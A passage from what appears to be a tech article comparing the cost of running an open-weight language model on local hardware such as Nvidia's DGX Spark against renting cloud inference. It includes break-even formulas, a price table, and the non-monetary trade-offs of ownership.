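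The 200-gigabit ConnectX-7 card is harder to replace. Geerling calls it a huge part of the machine's value, although ordinary network traffic reached only 106 gigabits per second in his test. The full speed requires RDMA, which Nvidia's cluster software uses. Nvidia lists only 10-gigabit Ethernet for the RTX Spark desktops. Macs can connect using RDMA over Thunderbolt 5 at up to 120 gigabits per second. Apple says four Macs connected this way run a model up to three times as fast as one.

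Dell's GB10 computer costs only $311 more than its RTX Spark desktop with the same memory and storage, which gives an idea of what the networking card adds to the price. The difference isn't purely for networking, because the GB10 computer also comes with Nvidia's version of Linux instead of Windows. The extra $311 is worth paying only for someone who might connect two units later.

### The break-even sum

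A buyer who mainly wants to save money should also compare these machines with paying a cloud company to run the same open-weight model. Such companies charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The time a machine takes to pay for itself is:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{purchase price} - \text{resale value}}{\text{fees avoided per year} - \text{electricity per year}}$$

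At 48 tokens per second, a DGX Spark running Qwen3.8-27B around the clock would write about 1.5 billion tokens a year:

$$48 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \approx 1.51\ \text{billion}$$

For every dollar a cloud company charges per million output tokens, the owner therefore avoids about $1,500 a year in fees. At an average draw of 170 watts, the machine would use roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $270 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

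If the cloud price were $2 per million output tokens, an owner who ran the machine continuously would avoid about $3,030 a year in fees and pay $270 a year for electricity, so the $4,999 machine would pay for itself in 1.8 years. Hardly anyone needs a model to generate text continuously for that long, so payback would usually take longer.

If the machine generates text for four hours a day, the avoided fees fall to about $505 a year and the electricity to $45. Breaking even then takes almost 11 years, probably longer than the machine will be useful. Even four hours a day is heavy use for one person, at about 690,000 tokens, or around seven novels' worth of text.

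Cloud companies set different prices for the same open model and change them often, so the table gives the price per million output tokens at which a $4,999 machine pays for itself in three years. It assumes the machine has no resale value and leaves out input tokens. If the cheapest acceptable cloud service charges less than the price shown, renting costs less.

| How the machine runs Qwen3.8-27B | 1 hour a day | 4 hours a day | 24 hours a day |
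|---|---|---|---|
| One request, 11 tokens per second | $116 | $30 | $5.60 |
| One request, 48 tokens per second | $27 | $6.80 | $1.30 |
| Eight requests, 221 tokens per second combined | $5.80 | $1.50 | $0.30 |

Setting up speculative decoding makes a huge difference to the economics. So does giving the machine several jobs at once.

The bottom right figure also suggests why renting is usually cheaper for one person. A company that kept a single DGX Spark busy all day with eight requests at once could cover its hardware and electricity at 30 cents per million tokens. Cloud companies use data-center processors with far more bandwidth, which serve many more customers at once. They also have to pay staff and make a profit, but competition should keep the price of a 27-billion-parameter model well below the $6.80 per million tokens that it costs a solo owner who uses the machine four hours a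 day.

### Input tokens

Input tokens improve the case for owning because agents read much more than they write, and a cloud company usually charges for the whole prompt at every step. Say an agent adds 1,000 new tokens to a 20,000-token prompt and writes 500. Assume that new input costs a fifth as much as output, and that input the company has already cached costs a tenth as much as new input. If $p$ is the price of one output token, the step costs:

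$$500p + 1{,}000 \times \frac{p}{5} + 20{,}000 \times \frac{p}{50} = 1{,}100p$$

Fees for the tokens the model reads more than double the bill. On the owner's machine, cached tokens take no extra time, and new ones add only time. If the machine reads 500 tokens per second, the step takes 12.4 seconds instead of 10.4. The owner avoids 2.2 times the fees in 1.2 times the time, so the break-even price would fall by almost half, from the $6.80 in the table to about $3.70.

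That is a big improvement, and it could make buying the better choice for an agent that works all day. For one that works a few hours a day, the cost is still higher than what many cloud companies are likely to need to charge for a model this small.

A cheaper machine or a later resale also lowers the break-even price. If GMKtec's $2,349 computer can run the same software at a similar speed, its break-even prices are less than half of those in the table. An owner who sold the DGX Spark for $2,000 after three years would need to recover only $2,999, which cuts the hardware part of the break-even price by 40 percent.

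### What the sum leaves out

The comparison so far assumes that the owner would rent the same model, but many people would rent a stronger one. Closed models usually cost more per token, so replacing one with a local model saves more money, but only on tasks the local model can do well. If the owner has to spend an hour fixing the weaker model's code, that time can easily be worth more than a day's tokens.

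A subscription is simpler for light use. $4,999 would pay for almost 21 years at $20 a month, and a subscription often includes models that no DGX Spark can run. But its usage limits make it unsuitable for an agent that runs around the clock.

Renting also avoids the risks of owning a machine, which may break and would quickly lose resale value if the memory shortage ended and memory became cheap again. A customer who rents can switch to a better model the day it appears, or stop paying after a month.

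Ownership also has advantages that are hard to price. A law firm that can't send client files to a cloud company can't use the cheaper service, which charges $1.50 per million tokens against $6.80 on the owned machine. An owner can keep using the same version of a model for years, while a cloud company may withdraw it. People who want to learn how models work can fine-tune them, change the software and run experiments overnight without rental charges. For that purpose, the Mac Studio and GMKtec prices are still worth comparing before buying, since most of those experiments don't need 200-gigabit networking.
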